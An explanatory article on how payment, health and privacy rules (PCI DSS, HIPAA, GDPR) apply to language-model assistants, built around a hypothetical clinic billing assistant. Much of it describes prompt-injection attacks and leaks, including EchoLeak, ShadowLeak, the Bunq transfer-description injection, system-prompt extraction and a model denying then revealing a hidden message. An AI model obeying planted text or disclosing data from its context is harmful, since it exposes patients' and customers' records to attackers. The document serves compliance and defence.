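# Payment, health and privacy compliance rules applied to large language models

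## What do payment, health and privacy rules require of software?

Companies use large language models to answer customers, summarise files and look things up in internal databases. Much of the text involved concerns identifiable people, including their debts, illnesses and payment cards. Rules for handling such data long predate the models, and three sets matter most: PCI DSS (the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard), HIPAA (the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996) and the GDPR (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation). All three assume that an organisation can specify who may see a piece of data, record who saw it, and keep it out of places where nobody needs it. Language models make each of these harder because they take text from many sources into one input and can repeat any of it in an answer.

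### The three regimes

PCI DSS is a contractual standard, not a law. Version 4.0.1, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, and to those whose systems could affect its security, including shops, banks, payment processors and many of their suppliers. The Council maintains the standard, but each card brand enforces it through its own compliance programme, according to the Council's *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC on the compliance validation* (2013). In practice, the brands impose the standard by contract on acquirers (the banks that handle card payments for merchants), which then impose it on merchants. A merchant that doesn't comply risks charges from its bank and eventually losing the ability to take cards.

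The standard defines cardholder data by the primary account number, or PAN, the long number on a payment card. The cardholder's name, the expiry date and the service code count as cardholder data when they accompany it. A stricter rule bars everyone except card issuers from storing the verification code, the PIN or the full contents of the magnetic stripe, even in encrypted form, after the bank has approved or declined the payment. Version 4.0.1 remains current, though in June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council opened a review of it as the first step towards a successor. The Council's *Request for Comments* invited suggestions on how the standard could support AI.

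HIPAA is a US federal law, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules under it. The Privacy Rule governs how organisations use and disclose protected health information (PHI), whether on paper, on screen or in speech. The Security Rule adds safeguards for electronic PHI. According to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, that rule binds health plans, clearing houses, providers that send health information electronically in certain standard transactions (usually insurance claims), and business associates, which are companies that handle PHI on behalf of any of these. A 2009 statute made business associates directly liable for penalties. HIPAA does not apply to companies outside these groups, such as many makers of consumer fitness apps, even if they hold a great deal of health information. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates possible violations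 and enforces the rules.

HHS is revising both the HIPAA Privacy Rule and the Security Rule. According to Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026), a final rule of November 2026 amends the Privacy Rule on care coordination and on patients' rights to their own information. Gayed's *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (2026) gives an effective date of 19 January 2027 and a compliance deadline of 19 July. HHS has delayed a larger overhaul of the Security Rule, moving the target date for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). Until then, the technical safeguards for electronic health data are those that HHS published in 2003 and last amended in 2013.

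The GDPR is the broadest of the three. It has applied directly in every EU member state since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and Article 9 gives health data extra protection. The regulation binds controllers, who decide why and how to use the data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. National data protection authorities enforce it and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

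### The duties they share

These texts differ in length and legal force, but all share three duties. An organisation must give each person and program only the access their task needs, a principle security engineers call least privilege. It must also record who accessed which data and when, and hold no more data than it needs.

| Duty | PCI DSS v4.0.1 | HIPAA (45 CFR) | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access | 7.2.1, 7.2.5, 7.3.3, 8.2.1 | 164.312(a) and (d) | Articles 5(1)(f), 25(2), 32 |
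| Record access | 10.2.1.1, 10.2.2, 10.5.1 | 164.312(b) | Articles 5(2), 32 (by implication) |
| Hold no more than needed | 3.2.1, 3.3.1 | 164.502(b), 164.514(d) | Articles 5(1)(c), 5(1)(e), 25 |

The rules correspond less closely than a table suggests. For logging, PCI DSS specifies what each entry must contain (the user, the type of event, the date and time, success or failure, the origin, and the data or system affected) and requires organisations to keep the log for at least twelve months. The Security Rule covers logging in one sentence, which requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic PHI but does not specify any fields (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). The GDPR has no express duty to log each access, but the duty follows from its general obligations to keep data secure and to be able to demonstrate compliance. Article 30 requires records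 of the kinds of processing an organisation carries out, not of each time an employee opens a file.

The third duty varies even more. PCI DSS limits what an organisation stores and for how long. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard covers using, disclosing and requesting PHI. Under the wording reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, an organisation must make "reasonable efforts" to limit PHI to what the purpose requires. J. J. Keller's *164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists exceptions, including disclosures to a provider for treatment and disclosures to the patient. A bill sent to the patient is therefore exempt, but a claim sent to an insurer and a billing clerk's own use of the patient's record fall under neither of these exceptions. The GDPR applies its limit to every operation on personal data, from collection to erasure.

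The same duties apply to the data whatever program handles it. HHS describes the Security Rule as "flexible, scalable, and technology neutral", and each organisation chooses its own measures after weighing its size, its technical capabilities, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks. Article 32 of the GDPR calls for a similar weighing. PCI DSS is more prescriptive, but for most requirements it also allows a "customized approach", in which an organisation meets the stated objective by other means and an assessor devises tests for those means. The ban on keeping verification codes is one of the exceptions. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which are otherwise only guidance, open with the point that using AI "does not remove or bypass" the need to meet any applicable requirement. A company that puts card or health data through a language model therefore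 has little room to argue that the rules don't apply, and it has to meet them with a component that behaves unlike the software most people had in mind when they wrote the rules.

### How ordinary software meets the duties

A hypothetical clinic in Boston accepts cards, files insurance claims electronically and markets video consultations to patients in Ireland, so payment, health and privacy rules all apply to it. Dana, a billing clerk, wants to know what a patient owes. She signs in to the billing program under her own user name and clicks on the patient's account. The program checks her role against a table of permissions, which allows billing clerks to read balances and the last four digits of a card but not clinical notes. It then queries the database for the balance. The database returns only the balance, and the program logs Dana's user name, the time, the record and the outcome.

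A specific part of that sequence handles each duty. The permission table limits access, the log records it, and the query keeps the rest of the patient's file off Dana's screen. The same request from the same role always produces the same decision, so a tester can test each combination of role and request, and an auditor can read the table. PCI DSS requires much of this pattern for stored card data. Under Requirement 7.2.6, users may query the data only through applications or similar programmed methods that apply their roles, and only the responsible administrators may query it directly.

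Conventional systems also fail, as when clerks change jobs but keep their old access rights, or colleagues share a password. The standard requires a review of user accounts every six months because of problems like these. But when such a system shows Dana something she should not see, an engineer can usually find the wrong entry and correct it.

### How a language model application works

A developer trains a model once and then runs it many times. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. (The EDPB also uses "inference" to mean deducing facts about a person.) The model itself ordinarily retains nothing from one run to the next, so the application around it has to supply everything relevant each time. All the text the model receives for one answer is called its context.

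The context contains more than the user's question. It starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might describe the job and forbid the model to reveal card numbers. The earlier part of the conversation follows. Many applications add retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in the company's documents that resemble the question and adds them to the context. Many also offer tools, which are functions the model can call by writing a request in a set format, such as a request for the billing record of patient 4471. The application, not the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. For a longer task, this loop may repeat dozens of times.

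The model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Markers show which parts came from the operator and which from the user, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight, but there is no permission check between the parts. An instruction never to reveal card numbers is text that influences the output, and other text in the same context can outweigh it, including text an attacker has planted to override it (prompt injection).

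The output comes from a partly random procedure. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At a low temperature (*T*), it almost always picks the most likely token, and a higher temperature gives more variety. The Council's *AI Principles* warn that the same input may therefore yield a different output, so a single test proves little. Suppose each answer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing a card number. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the chance of at least one disclosure in a thousand answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

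### A billing assistant, step by step

Suppose the clinic gives its billing staff a chat assistant that uses a language model on an outside provider's servers and a tool that fetches billing records. Each record holds the patient's name, birth date, diagnosis, card number and charges. Aoife Byrne, a patient in Galway, had a larger bill in March than in February, and Dana asks the assistant why.

The three sets of rules overlap on Byrne's record. Her card number is a PAN under PCI DSS, PHI under HIPAA (because it is part of a record of payment for her care) and personal data under the GDPR. All three also cover her name, which PCI DSS includes because it appears with the PAN. Her diagnosis and birth date are not card data, so only HIPAA and the GDPR cover them.

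Dana signs in, and the application sends her question to the provider along with the system prompt and the conversation so far, so Byrne's name leaves the clinic. The provider is a third-party service provider under PCI DSS, a business associate under HIPAA and usually a processor under the GDPR. Each of these roles comes with obligations about contracts and oversight.

The model outputs a request for Byrne's record, and the application queries the database. This is the first step where the duty to limit access applies, and the difficulty is deciding whose access to limit. In a simple design, the assistant has one account that can read every billing record, so the database checks the assistant's rights but not Dana's. The rules also cover programs. HIPAA's access standard applies to "persons or software programs", and Requirement 7.2.5 of PCI DSS holds application accounts to least privilege.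 But even the least privilege that lets an assistant serve the whole billing office is more than any one clerk may need.

The application adds the returned record to the context, where the duty to hold no more data than needed applies. Answering Dana's question requires two sets of charges, and perhaps the diagnosis if that explains an extra test, but not the birth date or the card number. The clinic could rewrite the tool to return only charges, or it could mask the record by replacing the personal details with placeholders before the text goes to the model. Either change would take away some of the appeal of a general assistant, which is that nobody has to predict which field the next question will involve.

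The duty to limit access applies again when the model writes its answer. Dana is allowed to see only the last four digits of the card, but the full number is in the context. The model's trained tendency to follow the system prompt, along with any filter the clinic has placed on the output, keeps the other digits off her screen. After she has her answer, the record stays in the conversation and goes back to the provider with her next question, even if that question is about someone else.

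Finally, the clinic has to record who accessed the data. The database log shows that the assistant's account read Byrne's record, but PCI DSS requires a log of access by each individual user, so the application has to store Dana's identity alongside the query. To find out later what Dana learned, the clinic would also need the context and the answer, and the *AI Principles* recommend logging enough, where possible, to audit the prompts and the reasoning behind an output. A full log of that kind contains the card number and the diagnosis, so it is a new store of sensitive data that the clinic must protect and eventually delete. Recording more detail also means keeping more data the clinic does not need, while the PCI DSS guidance on audit logs advises keeping only essential information in them.

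Opening the assistant to patients would change some of these duties. PCI DSS's access, identification and logging requirements do not apply to cardholders' own use, and HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not apply when a clinic discloses a patient's information to that patient. The assistant's own account would remain subject to the rules, and neither exception would cover the clinic if Byrne asked about her bill and the assistant showed her another patient's bill.

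## How do language models disclose what they were given?

Byrne could see another patient's bill for several unrelated reasons. She might ask for it, and the model might comply. A document might contain text that an outsider planted to redirect the model. The search program might fetch the wrong file, or the web server might send her an answer meant for somebody else. Any of these can cause a context leak, the disclosure of material in a model's context to someone not entitled to it. Engineers would fix each one in a different part of the system, so fixing one does not make a company safer from the others.

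Models can also repeat passages they memorised in training. This text comes from the model's parameters, not its context, so it matters to the clinic only if someone trains a model on the clinic's records.

### A user asks for it

Dana might innocently ask the assistant to print Byrne's whole record, including the full card number, so that she can check it for errors. A dishonest colleague might invent an emergency to get the same record. In both cases, only the system prompt and any output filter could stop the assistant from disclosing it. Filters catch card numbers more easily than diagnoses, because a card number has a recognisable format, while a diagnosis can appear in all sorts of ordinary words.

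Operators have struggled to keep even their own instructions secret. In November 2026, a little over two hours after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2, a well-known hacker called Pliny published the full system prompt and tool definitions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The text ran to 953,659 characters, according to 凤凰网's news report *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), about thirty times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had put on its website. The leak exposed no customer data. But Pliny also hid a message in the model's input, and the model's output first denied that the message was there and then revealed it. A billing record in the model's input has no stronger protection than that message had.

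A user can extract only what the context contains or what the tools will fetch, so the danger arises when the assistant is allowed to access data that the user is not.

### Hostile text redirects the model

With prompt injection, the attacker may have no access to the assistant. Most documented attacks follow the same outline. An outsider puts text where the application will later read it, such as in an email, a web page or a form. When an employee asks an ordinary question, the application adds that text to the context alongside private data. The model follows the planted text as though it were an instruction, and its output sends the private data out through a feature that connects to external systems.

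Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at the Dutch digital bank Bunq that resembles the billing assistant case. They sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transaction's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description, and the planted text could turn the answer into a convincing, personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. The injected text changed what the customer saw but did not itself send data to the attacker. Anyone who could send the customer two cents could fill in the description field, and the clinic's billing records have similar fields, such as the reference a patient types with a payment or the note an insurer attaches to a claim.

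Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from an employee's emails, chats and files, has the longest record of such flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link. The data was stolen only if the victim clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Labs found in January 2025, allowed what security researchers call a "zero-click" attack. The victim did not have to click a link or even open the email, but only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the message.

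*EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack of that name got past a classifier meant to spot injected instructions, a filter that removed outgoing links, and a rule limiting which web domains the application could contact. The domain rule failed because the attack went through a Microsoft service on the approved list. In Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), Aim Labs named the technique "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from outside an organisation makes the model draw on data from inside it. Ravia warned that other assistants using retrieval might have the same weakness.

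Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's deep research, an agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail inbox if the user connects it. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, where security software at the user's company could not detect it. OpenAI learned of the flaw on 18 June 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Salesforce Agentforce, which runs agents over a company's customer records, was vulnerable through a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce Ben, a trade news site, reported that any company whose agents regularly processed those enquiries might have been affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* put the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

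Researchers have published at least four more cases since June 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) showed that one click by the victim could make Copilot disclose emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. In August, the security company Varonis described CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that its researchers found partly by questioning Copilot about itself (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). CoSnitch also tampered with Copilot's memory, the notes it carries between conversations, so a single injection could affect later ones. Microsoft has patched CoSnitch.

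Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a different kind of flaw in Grok, xAI's assistant, in which the model decrypted instructions that arrived in encrypted form. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), safety filters did not detect the instructions because they usually scan input as fixed text. In the most recent case, made public on 3 December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presented three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), adds that a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

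| Case and date made public | Product | Data at risk | Control that failed | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Sensitive data in the user's Copilot session | Injection classifier, link filter, domain rule | Microsoft patch, before the June advisory (CVE-2025-32711) | *EchoLeak* |
| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | ChatGPT deep research | Gmail inbox | Company monitoring, which could not see OpenAI's servers | OpenAI patch, early August 2025 | ThaiCERT |
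| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Customer records | Limits on where output could go, including an expired domain | List of trusted addresses enforced, domain secured again | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Grok, August 2026 | Grok | Chat histories | Filters that scan input as fixed text | None at the time of the report, though Adversa AI had reported the flaw in June | SC Media |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Work emails, chats and files | Injection defences, block on outgoing traffic | Microsoft patches of 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | AIAIAI.FYI |

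Researchers built all five attacks as demonstrations. Those who discovered EchoLeak and ReLeak knew of no real attacks using them. *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, treats ShadowLeak as a flaw that "could have directly led to harm". But a customer might never know about an attack that took data from the provider's servers, because only the provider has logs to search for signs of it.

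Several of the fixes close only the route that the researchers used to get data out. Salesforce restricted the addresses that output could reach, and Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Closing a route is worthwhile because an injection can't steal data without a way to send it out, but the model remains as easy to redirect as before, and the next attacker will look for another route. Cato, whose team includes the people who found EchoLeak, concluded that "too little progress has been made" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the February 2024 flaw, EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak all concern Microsoft's Copilot products and span less than three years.

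### Retrieval brings in the wrong file

A language model can disclose private material without any attacker if the application fetches something the user shouldn't see. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant search a shared drive, using an account that can read every folder. Dana asks about refunds, and the passage that best matches her question is in a manager's notes on a colleague's sick leave. The search program returns that passage, and the model summarises it as it would any other. The same can happen when the search applies each user's permissions, if those permissions are out of date. A file mistakenly shared with the whole office may go unread for years, until a search program starts comparing it with everyone's questions.

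A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 shows how a control on retrieval can fail. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that keeps Copilot from processing items with that label. Customers noticed on 21 January that Copilot was summarising labelled emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft corrected it with a configuration update, and that emails from before 20 February might have been affected.

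TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that the customer material Copilot processed included protected health information, and that Britain's National Health Service flagged the problem internally. Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

Microsoft said in its defence that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) replies that this misses the reason organisations use confidentiality labels. If Copilot showed people only their own sent mail and drafts, there was no context leak in the strict sense, because nobody received material they weren't entitled to. But the organisations had decided to keep those emails out of the model's context, and the software put them there. The failure concerns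 the duty to keep data out of places where nobody needs it, and a test that only checked who could read the answers would have missed it.

### Ordinary software mixes up users

A software bug, rather than a language model's behaviour, caused the best-documented leak of payment details from a chatbot company. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI then found that the same bug might have exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Those details were names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Full card numbers were not visible.

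The cause was a fault in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch temporarily stored user data. Requests shared a pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed behind in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the reply was of the type the server expected, so a subscriber's account page displayed someone else's details. A change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day had sharply increased the number of cancellations.

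OpenAI patched the library with its maintainers, notified affected users and added a check that the data it fetches belongs to the user who requested it. It believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else. The check is an ordinary comparison of two user identities and gives the same result every time. A model's free-text answer might mix facts from several records, and it has no user identity attached to compare.

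Attackers can also cross from one account to another on purpose, as with the September 2026 flaw described in Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (2026). Data can also escape at companies further along the chain. Faisal's *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (2026) reports that attackers had breached three providers without the providers knowing.

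### Is randomness to blame?

Removing the randomness from a model's answers would not stop these leaks, although randomness does make a rare disclosure hard to catch in testing and hard to reproduce afterwards. Suppose the clinic turns the temperature down until the output is a fixed function of the context, *f*(*c*). An attacker who adds text *a* to the context gets *f*(*c* + *a*), which is also fixed and may well contain the card number. Fixed output even helps the attacker in one respect, because a planted text that works once will work again whenever the rest of the context is the same, whereas a randomised model might sometimes ignore it.

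If a model whose wording varies widely between answers receives only Byrne's charges for February and March, it may explain the difference badly or get the sum wrong, but it can't disclose a card number it wasn't given. Even a model with no randomness can leak a card number that it was given.

A model is open to manipulation because nothing enforces a boundary between the instructions and the data in its context. In Vissers and Van hamme's bank transfer example, the description is data written by a third party, but once it is in the context the model "may interpret it as an instruction rather than as data". Their company, Blue41, sells protection against such attacks, though their argument is based on how these applications work and not on its products.

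Databases once had a comparable weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web form fields meant for names or addresses, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Training it to favour the operator's text makes an injection less likely to succeed but does not rule it out, so some designs try to enforce the boundary between instructions and data outside the model.

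An attacker can test deceptive text on the same commercial product a clinic uses, as often as they like and without alerting anyone at the clinic. Text that works may then work against many of the product's other customers. This makes the problem worse than that of a clerk who falls for a deceptive email, though the comparison is partly fair, since no data protection rule has ever required staff who are impossible to fool.

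Some disclosures come from conventional programming errors rather than the missing boundary. The 2023 ChatGPT fault and the Copilot label fault were both of this kind, and they are the only cases here known to have affected real users. A company that worried only about prompt injection would have been unprepared for both.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the product around the model, the number of attempts and the defences in place. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures in the system cards that describe its tests of each new model. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without added safeguards. Attacks succeeded far more often when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and used extended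 thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. A single attempt then succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual rate after 200 attempts was lower, which suggests that in some of the tested situations every attempt failed, while in others the attack succeeded quickly. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still work reliably in a few situations, and an attacker would look for those. The safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

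Newer models resist attacks better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, reports an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusts to the model's defences, and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, attackers fail in almost every scenario. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰, or about 56%. That probability would be lower if the successes cluster in a few scenarios.

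Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but described its vulnerability to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. For Sonnet 5, another model from June, Anthropic reported a particular improvement in resistance to injection over Sonnet 4.6. It measured this partly on a new benchmark, which makes progress between models harder to track. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the June figures may understate what its best models can resist.

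None of these tests used an assistant that reads billing records, and the results for a single model ranged from 0% to 78.6% across settings, so a rate measured in one setting is a poor predictor of the rate in another. The clinic would have to test its own assistant with its own tools and filters in place. An outsider can send the clinic as many emails as they like, so the success rate after many attempts is a better measure of its risk than the rate for a single attempt.

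## What does the payment card standard require?

An attacker who redirects the clinic's assistant can take only the data the assistant can reach, so the clinic needs to know where its card data goes. Under PCI DSS, an organisation also starts by tracing its card data. Before an assessment, it identifies the systems that handle the data and any others that could affect the data's security. These systems are "in scope", which means the standard's requirements apply to them.

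According to the PCI Security Standards Council, version 4.0.1 neither added nor deleted requirements, so their substance dates from version 4.0 of March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of them still apply to the billing assistant, because they cover software in general and the accounts that programs use. Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, objects that the standard does not address AI agents at all, but that is true only of its wording.

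### Which parts of the assistant are in scope?

The scope centres on the cardholder data environment, which comprises the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, and any system with an unrestricted connection to them. The PCI Security Standards Council also includes systems outside that environment that could affect the data's security, such as a server that checks passwords. When the billing tool returns Byrne's full card number, the clinic's application transmits it and the provider's model processes it, so both are in scope even if neither saves a copy.

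A model can be in scope even if card numbers never enter its context. A component is out of scope only if an attacker who compromised it still could not affect the security of card data. Because of prompt injection, the clinic should assume that an attacker can control the model's output, and check what the tools would then do. A model whose tools can reset a clerk's password would be in scope, while one that can only look up opening hours on a separate network would not.

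The retrieval store, which holds the documents the search program uses, is in scope if any document contains a card number. The standard covers every format, including scanned forms and call recordings, so a clinic that indexes ten years of correspondence will probably index some card numbers. Saved conversations, prompt logs and error reports can come into scope in the same way. The clinic has to confirm its scope every year by identifying all locations and flows of card data, and an assistant adds several to those of the old billing program.

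People also send card numbers without being asked, as when a patient types one into a chat window to ask about a payment. The clinic can either bring that channel into the standard's scope and secure it, or securely delete the data and take steps to stop people sending more. A filter that deletes card numbers has to run before the application calls the provider, because afterwards the provider may also have a copy.

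Encryption does not put card data out of scope for an ordinary model provider, which has to decrypt the clinic's request because the model needs readable text. A provider that receives only encrypted card data and cannot decrypt it, such as a backup company, may be able to treat the data as out of scope.

### Storing and sending card data (Requirements 3 and 4)

Under Requirement 3.5.1, organisations must make the PAN unreadable wherever they store it, including in backups, audit logs and troubleshooting logs. They may use keyed hashes, truncation (permanently removing some digits), substitute values called index tokens, or strong encryption. Encrypting a server's whole disk is not enough, because the system decrypts the disk automatically while it runs. If the clinic kept its chat history as ordinary text on an encrypted disk, a single conversation containing Byrne's card number would break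 the rule.

The clinic also needs a documented business reason for how long it keeps card data, and must check at least every three months that it has deleted any data held longer than that. These rules also cover copies that an outside provider stores, in any region. A chat product that keeps conversations indefinitely by default would fail this requirement if a conversation contained a card number.

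Suppose Byrne types her card number and verification code into the chat to pay. The standard bans storing the code once the bank has responded, though the Council's guidance allows an organisation to hold it briefly in working memory if it has a legitimate business need and removes the code as soon as that need ends. A running model's context might qualify, but a conversation saved to disk would not. Assessors check debugging logs and the memory dumps that programs leave after a crash for stray codes.

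When a card number is displayed, most staff may see no more than the opening digits that identify the card's issuer and the last four digits. The clinic must list the roles that need to see more. The standard uses the term "masking" narrowly for this practice of hiding digits on a screen or page while the system still holds the whole number.

A properly configured encrypted connection to the model provider satisfies Requirement 4's rule on sending a PAN over the internet. PANs sent by email, text message or chat need the same protection, even when a customer asks to receive the number that way. An assistant that can email patients could therefore break Requirement 4.2.2 by sending one unencrypted message containing a PAN.

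### Changing and testing the software (Requirements 6 and 11)

Requirement 6.2.4 obliges developers to use methods that "prevent or mitigate" common attacks on software written by or for the organisation. Its examples include database injection attacks and other "injection-type flaws", a term that fits prompt injection although the list does not name it. The requirement does not apply to third-party software, so it covers the application that the clinic built around the model but not the provider's model. The clinic therefore needs defences in its own code, however the provider has trained the model.

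PCI DSS requires any change to a live system to have a documented reason, approval, security testing and a way to return to a secure state. The clinic would be wise to treat an edit to the system prompt as such a change, even if it only rewords a sentence. Providers also replace their models. The standard lists changes to supporting third-party services among those an organisation must evaluate as possibly significant, and after a significant change the clinic must confirm that all applicable requirements are still in place. It can't do that if it doesn't know the model has been replaced, so it would want a fixed model version and notice of any withdrawal.

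Testers may not use live card numbers outside a fully protected environment, so the clinic can't copy last month's billing records into a trial version of the assistant. Requirement 11 calls for vulnerability scans every quarter and after significant changes. These scans look for known flaws in software and network settings, so a clean result is little evidence of whether a sentence in a payment reference could redirect the model. Requirement 11 also calls for penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system as an intruder would. These tests are more useful here if the clinic asks the testers to try planted text.

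### Access and identity (Requirements 7 and 8)

PCI DSS requires an access control system that denies everything unless a rule permits it. The stated objective of Requirement 7.3.1 is that organisations manage access rights "via mechanisms intended for that purpose". A system prompt that forbids the model to show full card numbers is poorly suited to this, because the model usually but not always follows it. The access check belongs in the billing tool or the database, where a program can compare the user's role with the data requested.

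Some assistants write a new database query for each question. That design is hard to reconcile with Requirement 7.2.6, which bars ordinary users from "direct unfiltered (ad hoc) query access". The user doesn't write the query, but their question determines it. A tool that runs a few prepared queries with fixed fields is much closer to the stored procedures that the standard gives as an acceptable example.

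Requirement 8.6 covers the assistant's own account. If a person could also sign in with that account, the clinic may not write its password into scripts, configuration files or source code. Putting the password in the system prompt would be even worse, given how quickly Pliny published Claude Code's system prompt. The clinic must also change the password periodically and, under Requirement 7.2.5.1, review the account's access rights at intervals based on a risk analysis.

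### Logs, suppliers and incidents (Requirements 10 and 12)

The clinic has to record each access, protect its logs from alteration, and use automated tools to review the logs of every system that handles card data at least once a day. The guidance recommends comparing activity with a normal baseline. That comparison is harder when an assistant reads records for twenty clerks through one account. If one clerk looks up 300 patients in an afternoon, her searches may be hard to distinguish from the account's usual traffic unless each log entry names the person who asked.

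Under Requirement 12.8, which covers suppliers, the clinic must investigate a model provider before using it, have an appropriate agreement with it, establish who is responsible for which requirements, and check its compliance status at least once a year. The clinic can meet Requirement 12.8 even if the provider does not comply with PCI DSS. But if the provider's service may affect the security of the clinic's card data, the clinic's own assessment includes the relevant requirements, and any gap at the provider is also a gap in the clinic's compliance. Every organisation also needs an incident response plan, even if it never stores card numbers.

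### The Council's AI Principles

The PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the *AI Principles* among that year's guidance for all its standards. Only one of the twenty principles is a "must", and it requires AI systems to comply with whichever requirements already apply. The Council adds that an AI system's complexity does not excuse non-compliance. The other nineteen are advice, so ignoring one is not in itself a breach of PCI DSS, though several restate duties that are binding elsewhere. This table lists the thirteen "should" and "should not" principles and how each applies to the clinic.

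| Principle | PCI DSS requirement cited | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Should not trust AI with high-impact secrets or unprotected sensitive data | None | Keep full card numbers and passwords out of the context |
| Should not give AI tasks that require someone to accept formal responsibility | None | A manager approves each clerk's access |
| Should not use AI to generate secret random values | None | Use a proper generator for passwords |
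| Should not automate the whole process of building and releasing software | 6 | A person oversees changes to the billing tool |
| Should not give AI access it doesn't need | 7 | The tool returns charges and leaves out birth dates |
| Should give AI account data only when suitably protected | 3, 4 | The tool returns the last four digits |
| Should log and monitor AI actions and hold one person responsible | 10 | A named manager answers for the assistant |
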